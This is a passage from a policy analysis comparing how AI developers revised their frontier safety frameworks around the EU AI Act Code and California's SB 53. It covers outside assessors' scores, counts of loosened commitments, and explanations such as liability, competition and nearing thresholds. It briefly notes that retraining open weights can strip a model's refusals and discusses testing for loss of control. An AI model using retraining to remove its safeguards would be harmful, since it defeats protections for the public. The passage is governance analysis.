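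Meta now has to test a model more rigorously before it publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, so Meta will first train the model in dangerous subjects to estimate how dangerous others could make it. Meta must also assess whether its safeguards would withstand attackers who can retrain the model. These requirements should make it very difficult for Meta to release the weights of a high-risk model, because a few days of retraining may remove the model's refusals and Meta can't take the weights back.

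Security for unreleased weights improved less. Version 1.1 let only "a small number of experts" access a critical model. Version 2 replaces this with "heightened access controls" and adds a baseline of protection against insiders and outsiders, but doesn't specify how capable an attacker the baseline should stop. In both versions, Meta promises to protect a critical model only as far as is "commercially practicable", but doesn't apply that qualification to models at the high level, which is less dangerous.

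### Who decides, and who hears complaints

The Future of Life Institute had complained that it was unclear who sat on the "leadership team" in version 1.1. Version 2 makes the Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, identifies the Chief AI Officer as Alexandr Wang, under whom Meta is accelerating its AI work. The executive in charge of releasing models therefore also has the final say on whether they are safe enough. However, the framework is inconsistent about who must approve a deployment, since one passage allows either officer to do so and another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

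Meta also promises to let employees report breaches anonymously and to protect them from retaliation, neither of which version 1.1 mentioned. It was still developing the reporting procedure in April. All reports will go to Meta's internal governance function and ultimately to the Chief AI Officer and the Director, the two people whose decisions the reports are most likely to concern.

### The first report and the missing reasons

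Under version 2, Meta must publish a preparedness report for each new frontier model, with the risk level it assigned, its test results and any known weaknesses in the tests. The first report covers Muse Spark, which Meta announced alongside the framework. Meta summarises the results as "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured" and writes that its tests "confirm" that the model lacks the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk. "Confirm" is a strong word, given that the framework itself describes the testing of AI models as a "nascent science". The summary omits the test scores and the risk level Muse Spark reached before safeguards.

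Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that version 1.3 followed in September. An update needs its own report if, for example, it materially increases a model's abilities in the risk areas, but the rule applies only "as appropriate", so Meta has some discretion.

SB 53 required Meta to justify the new framework within 30 days. Meta published a change log with the text and was more candid in it than Google had been. The log records the change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" but gives no reason for it. In the announcement, Meta explains the update in general terms, saying that protection has to keep pace with more capable models. That is a good reason for adding loss of control, but not for dropping the word "stop". Whether it satisfies SB 53 depends on whether the statute requires one justification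 for the whole revision or one for each material change.

### Which of the signatories' additions Meta made

Meta's version 2 has much in common with the signatories' frameworks, including some of the Code's language. Meta will update the framework early if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the text is inadequate or that the company is not following it. Meta also promises its risk director sufficient "human, financial, and computational resources", the same three kinds that the Code lists.

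| Addition by signatories | In Meta's version 2? |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes, with two stages of tests |
| Harmful manipulation | No |
| An explicit rule on acceptable risk | Yes: safeguards must reduce the risk to moderate or lower, with example scores |
| A process for safety incidents | Yes, but in a single sentence |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | Yes, with summaries for the authorities "as appropriate" |
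| Yearly review | Yes |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI added harmful manipulation to a framework after the Code listed it. Meta did not include it, even as an emerging risk, and had no reason to under SB 53. The closest risk in version 2 of Meta's framework is large-scale fraud, which covers a model that manipulates thousands of people into giving up their savings but not one that sways an election.

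Meta's criteria, which require a risk to be new and either immediate or irreversible, partly explain the gap. Propaganda existed before AI and its effects usually build up slowly, so it does not easily meet them. Meta says it handles gradual harms through other safety processes. But loss of control also fit the criteria poorly, and Meta adapted its method to include it. The AI Act still obliges Meta to assess systemic risks, so the company may have addressed manipulation in unpublished material for the Commission.

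## What outside assessors found, and whether the laws explain the changes

Several outside groups have graded the frameworks or counted what they contain, both before and after the legal dates. None of the groups set out to measure the effect of the laws, so their results are indirect evidence at best.

The earliest of these is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025. Stelling, Yang and colleagues looked for quotes from AI companies that matched the Code's safety and security measures, and listed the measures for which they found fewer than three. They did not grade the companies, but their mapping is a useful baseline because it separates the parts of the Code that already had precedents in the industry from those that developers would have to write largely from scratch.

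### Scores and grades

METR counted the elements in each framework without judging their quality, so a company gets the same credit for one sentence as for a chapter. Its December 2025 table credits all twelve frameworks with safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a policy on updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine include conditions for halting a release.

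In a separate study that month, Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI assessed the same twelve developers much less favorably. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. METR had found accountability provisions in every framework, but the median score for governance in this study was 20%, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit.

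These low scores are measured against a deliberately high standard, with criteria drawn from industries that have managed deadly risks for decades. But a framework combining the best provision any company had written for each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by adopting provisions that others had already written. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary policy and excluded its compliance document as less comprehensive, so the 34% does not apply to the text Anthropic designated under SB 53.

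The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts give letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks. The grades appear in the July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions of its *AI Safety Index*. SaferAI also ran a round of assessments in July 2025, using 65 criteria and the same percentage scale, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

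| Developer | SaferAI, July 2025 | SaferAI, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | D+ | C+ | C |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | D+ | D+ | D |

The total scores SaferAI gave companies hardly changed in 2025, although xAI and Google DeepMind both issued new versions of their frameworks between its two rounds of assessment. The Future of Life Institute raised Google DeepMind's grade from D+ to C+ over the same period. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 covered more risks but described them more vaguely, and the two assessors seem to have weighed coverage against detail differently. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google's scores on several criteria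 because the new version was less detailed, while the institute's reviewers later praised it for adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use.

They also disagree about Meta, which SaferAI scores a point above Google DeepMind and the institute scores below it. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score only explicit commitments in the framework, and that Google's text relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

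Anthropic's grade rose, surprisingly, from C+ to B- in the first edition after it dropped its pause promise. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the panel also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, and the institute sets no weights, so each reviewer decides how heavily to weigh a dropped promise. The panel's membership also changed between rounds, and a different mix of reviewers could produce a one-step change in grade.

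The timing of the evidence also limits what the July 2026 grades can show. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, six days after OpenAI published its compliance document and four weeks before xAI's rewrite for the EU. xAI's fall to D therefore applies to the December text, which still had both numerical limits.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that companies' safety practices fell short of the standard set by the EU Code of Practice, citing weak independent oversight and a lack of measurable thresholds.

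### Counting changes one commitment at a time

Zhu compares each framework with its own earlier version, which is closer to the question here. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) loosened a commitment, dropped it or moved it elsewhere. The counts for each revision, in order of date, are:

| New version | Date | Loosened, dropped or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
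| Anthropic, RSP 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| xAI, second draft | February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI, first full version | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
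| Meta, version 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver, 2.0 | July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 |

The 75% figure leaves out new commitments, which matter a good deal in judging what the laws did. A developer that loosened three promises and added twenty would count as loosening 100% of what it changed. If additions count as tightening, the two directions are close to even, with about 250 changes one way and 230 the other. This count is crude because it treats all changes as equal, and a new yearly review does not make up for a lost promise to pause.

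Six of the revisions in the table came before SB 53 took effect, and six came after. Developers loosened 78% of the commitments they changed before the law and 72% after, which is no real difference with so few revisions. Additions rose from 52 to 121, but Meta made 57 of the later additions, and the other five revisions made 64. Naver's count of additions is too high because only a summary of its first framework is public in English.

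The method has a serious weakness, which Zhu acknowledges. Language models helped with the first pass of coding and did all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. On a sample of fifty items, coding by two other models gave a loosening share of 77–78%, compared with 85% from Zhu's own codes. The direction of the finding looks reliable, but the exact percentages do not. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, but if that introduced a bias, it did not favor Anthropic, whose February rewrite has one of the worst ratios in the table.

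Zhu mainly examines whether developers disclose their changes. Eight revisions came with some public account, but these accounts did not tell readers about 64% of the material changes and their direction. If naming the general area of a change counts as disclosure, the figure falls to 30%. By the stricter standard, developers failed to disclose 70% of loosenings and 52% of strengthenings. For instance, Anthropic's long explanation of RSP 3.0 never mentions that the company stopped keeping a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. SB 53's duty to justify material changes did not visibly improve disclosure. By the stricter standard, the undisclosed share was 60% before 2026 and 67% after.

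### Four explanations

Developers might have changed their frameworks for any of four reasons, and each would leave a different trail.

| Explanation | When changes should come | What the wording should look like | Who should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers copied in what the laws list | Shortly before a legal date | New passages in the laws' terms, few removals | Signatories add the Code's items; Meta adds only SB 53's |
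| Liability made developers avoid specific promises | After California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 | "Will" turns into "may", and numbers disappear | Companies SB 53 covers, in the documents it enforces |
| Models neared the old thresholds | Around a worrying test result | Edits to that threshold or to its consequences | Developers with the strongest models |
| Competitors set the pace | At any time, with or without a law | Exceptions tied to other companies, weaker promises to pause | Developers in a close race, wherever they operate |

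The explanations can all be partly true, even of the same revision.

### Copying in what the laws list

xAI's December 2025 version, with its statutory definition of catastrophe and its seven new sentences for SB 53, fits this explanation almost perfectly. By Zhu's count, xAI loosened one commitment and strengthened or added eight.

Harmful manipulation is the best test of whether the Code explains the changes, because it is on the EU's list of risks but not on California's. Five signatories added it to a framework after the Code listed it, while Meta, which had not signed, left it out. Zhu reproduces the changelog of Anthropic's compliance document, which shows that the company's "nascent" tiers for manipulation date from 2 March 2026, five months before EU enforcement began.

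A framework's resemblance to the Code is weaker evidence of the Code's influence than it seems, because the Code's drafters also borrowed from the industry. Stelling and colleagues made their mapping because companies were already doing some of what the Code asks for, and a developer that appears to have copied the Code may have used similar language since 2023. This objection mostly doesn't apply to manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 and restored it thirteen months later, after the Code had listed it. The new rules are the most likely reason for such a quick reversal.

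The contrast with Meta is weaker than it looks, however, because the AI Act also binds Meta, and manipulation does not easily meet the company's own criteria for choosing risks. The comparison is only suggestive, since it rests on one company and one missing risk.

Microsoft's revision is the clearest evidence that a law can change a framework, and in this case the change loosened a commitment. In 2025, Microsoft promised to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. In 2026, it changed the interval to twelve months. Zhu quotes the reason given in Microsoft's change log: "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The Code requires a review every twelve months, so Microsoft's earlier commitment exceeded the requirement. Aligning a framework with the law can therefore weaken commitments that go beyond the legal minimum, as well as strengthen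 those that fall short of it.

Copying cannot explain most of the removals. Neither law required Anthropic to drop its promise to pause or xAI to delete its limit on dishonesty.

### Fear of liability for a promise

Companies have a reason to promise less in writing when a broken promise can cost them $1 million. Stelling and colleagues concede that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but argue that this exposure is the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide.

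The timing does not support the simple explanation that the laws caused these changes. In October 2024, almost a year before SB 53 became law, Anthropic loosened, dropped or moved 47 of the 57 commitments it materially changed. OpenAI did the same to 30 of the 32 it materially changed in April 2025. xAI changed "would" to "may" in its emergency plans in August 2025, before the bill had passed. It later kept both of its numerical limits in the one version it wrote specifically for SB 53.

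Companies could have revised their frameworks in anticipation of the law. That might explain xAI's changes in August 2025, but it is an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's in October 2024. It does not explain why Meta added numerical thresholds for hacking in April 2026 to a document that is almost certainly enforceable under SB 53. Microsoft kept its firm promise to pause in a document that names the law.

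Anthropic's case also goes against the prediction, because the risk of a fine probably did not drive its February 2026 changes. If liability were the reason, Anthropic should have weakened the document that California could enforce and left the voluntary one strong. Instead, it loosened, dropped or moved 56 of the 60 commitments it changed in the RSP, which it had declared voluntary in December 2025.

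The evidence gives much better support to a narrower claim, that liability affects which document a company puts its promises in. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document for the law. On the available evidence, both tie fewer definite safeguards to their tiers in that document than in the voluntary policy as it stood when they wrote it. Zhu's totals don't capture this, because a document that is vague from the start has no earlier, more specific version to compare it with. The main objection is that OpenAI also had an administrative reason for a second document, which was to address two laws in one place. That explains why the document exists, but not why OpenAI copied its old thresholds into it almost word for word and left out the safeguards that used to go with them.

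Developers can hedge this way only because SB 53 lets them choose what their frameworks contain. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball considers this arguably a strength of the law, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. He may be right, but this freedom also lets a cautious lawyer satisfy the statute with a thinner document than the company's own safety staff would have written.

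### Thresholds that models had nearly reached

Several edits came suspiciously close to when a rule would have started to constrain the developer. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month it first activated those safeguards. In February 2026 it removed its lower threshold for automated research, two weeks after writing that it could barely rule out that a model had reached it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored above the example thresholds for hacking tests in the company's February draft. The full version, published a month after the release, had no such thresholds.

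Other changes do not fit this explanation. xAI deleted its 50% limit on dishonesty shortly before reporting a rate below 1%. In September 2025, Google removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI research, and more than a year later it still found no significant acceleration. OpenAI is the hardest case to explain this way. It treated one model as High in cybersecurity and found that another was Critical, but did not change its Preparedness Framework. In the first case, though, it interpreted the framework as not requiring the disputed safeguards, so it did not need to edit the text.

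The timing of these revisions may be weak evidence of what caused them. The leading developers release models every few weeks, and some model is always close to some threshold, so almost any revision will follow a worrying result. For Anthropic there is evidence besides timing, since Karnofsky has described the pressure that the old thresholds created.

Even there, the motive is unclear. A company may move a threshold because it is inconvenient, or because the first model to approach it shows that it was badly drawn. Anthropic gives the second reason in the changelog of its compliance document, where it says it revised the weapons threshold in June 2026 to track the threat better. In the next entry, from July, it reports changing the tier for automated research to match version 3.4 of the RSP. In that case the legal document followed the voluntary one, the reverse of the order the copying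 explanation implies.

### Keeping up with competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks let the company consider rivals' models when judging its own. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had theirs by February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. These clauses all predate the final Code and SB 53, so neither can have prompted them in its final form.

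To use such a clause honestly, a company would have to show that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not add to the total risk. Williams and colleagues note that the frameworks do not explain how a company would do any of this, and they compare the reasoning to an airline asking a regulator for looser rules because a competitor has had more deaths. The third condition is especially doubtful, because some harms grow with the number of people using a poorly protected model, and attackers can combine two models with different strengths.

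The choice of which commitments to loosen is also consistent with competitive pressure. Promises to pause put a company at the greatest disadvantage in a race, and the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened theirs. Its verdict on Meta is debatable, since Meta's new condition for continuing is stricter on paper. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave competition as a reason, telling *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher. She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate anything that held back returns.

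But competition has been intense throughout, and a constant pressure can't explain why a company changes its framework in one month and not another. It also can't explain why developers sometimes acted against that pressure. OpenAI left its competitor clause out of its compliance document. Meta now measures new dangers mainly against a world without general-purpose AI, which makes it harder to excuse a risk by pointing to a careless rival. And in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest training run, at real cost, under a voluntary rule it could have tried to argue its way around.

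The laws may explain the first two exceptions. Measure 4.2 of the Code contains no exemption for a company whose rivals are worse. According to Williams and colleagues, the Code appears to allow comparisons with openly available models when a developer sets its security, but it is less clear whether it allows them for safeguards against misuse. A developer that has to defend its criteria to the AI Office has some reason to leave competitors out of them.

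So competition is a good explanation for what developers gave up but a poor one for when they rewrote their documents, and the reverse is true of copying. Both explanations can hold at once. A legal deadline forces a company to reopen its framework, which lets people inside try to drop a burdensome promise they already wanted gone. xAI's June 2026 revision looks like an example. xAI made ten additions, most of them traceable to the Code, and also loosened or removed 24 commitments, although nothing in the Code required it to. Anthropic's February rewrite does not fit this account, since it came nearly two months after one legal date and more than five months before the other.

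### What the AI Office has and the public does not

All of these assessors worked from public documents, which for signatories of the Code may be only summaries of what the AI Office receives. When xAI removes its numbers from the public version, readers can't tell whether it dropped them or moved them into the version it gives the AI Office.

The private versions of the frameworks matter more for some of the four explanations than for others. Copying may be more common than it appears, because the private versions could contain items the public ones lack, such as tiers for manipulation at OpenAI. They matter most for testing the liability explanation. If a developer gave the AI Office firm limits and published vague ones, that would be good evidence that it feared being held to its words in California, or at least that it wanted to keep the limits from competitors and attackers. If both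 versions are equally vague, the developer has thinned the framework itself and not just the public text.

Under SB 53, having a more detailed private framework would not excuse a company for publishing a thin one. A detailed framework also does not prove good practice. Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores may underrate a company that does more than its documents describe and overrate one that does less. As an example of a company that does less, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results.

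The AI Office could answer part of this without publishing anyone's secrets. As Zhu points out, it already receives every update, so it could compare the versions and count the changes that each signatory's public account leaves out.
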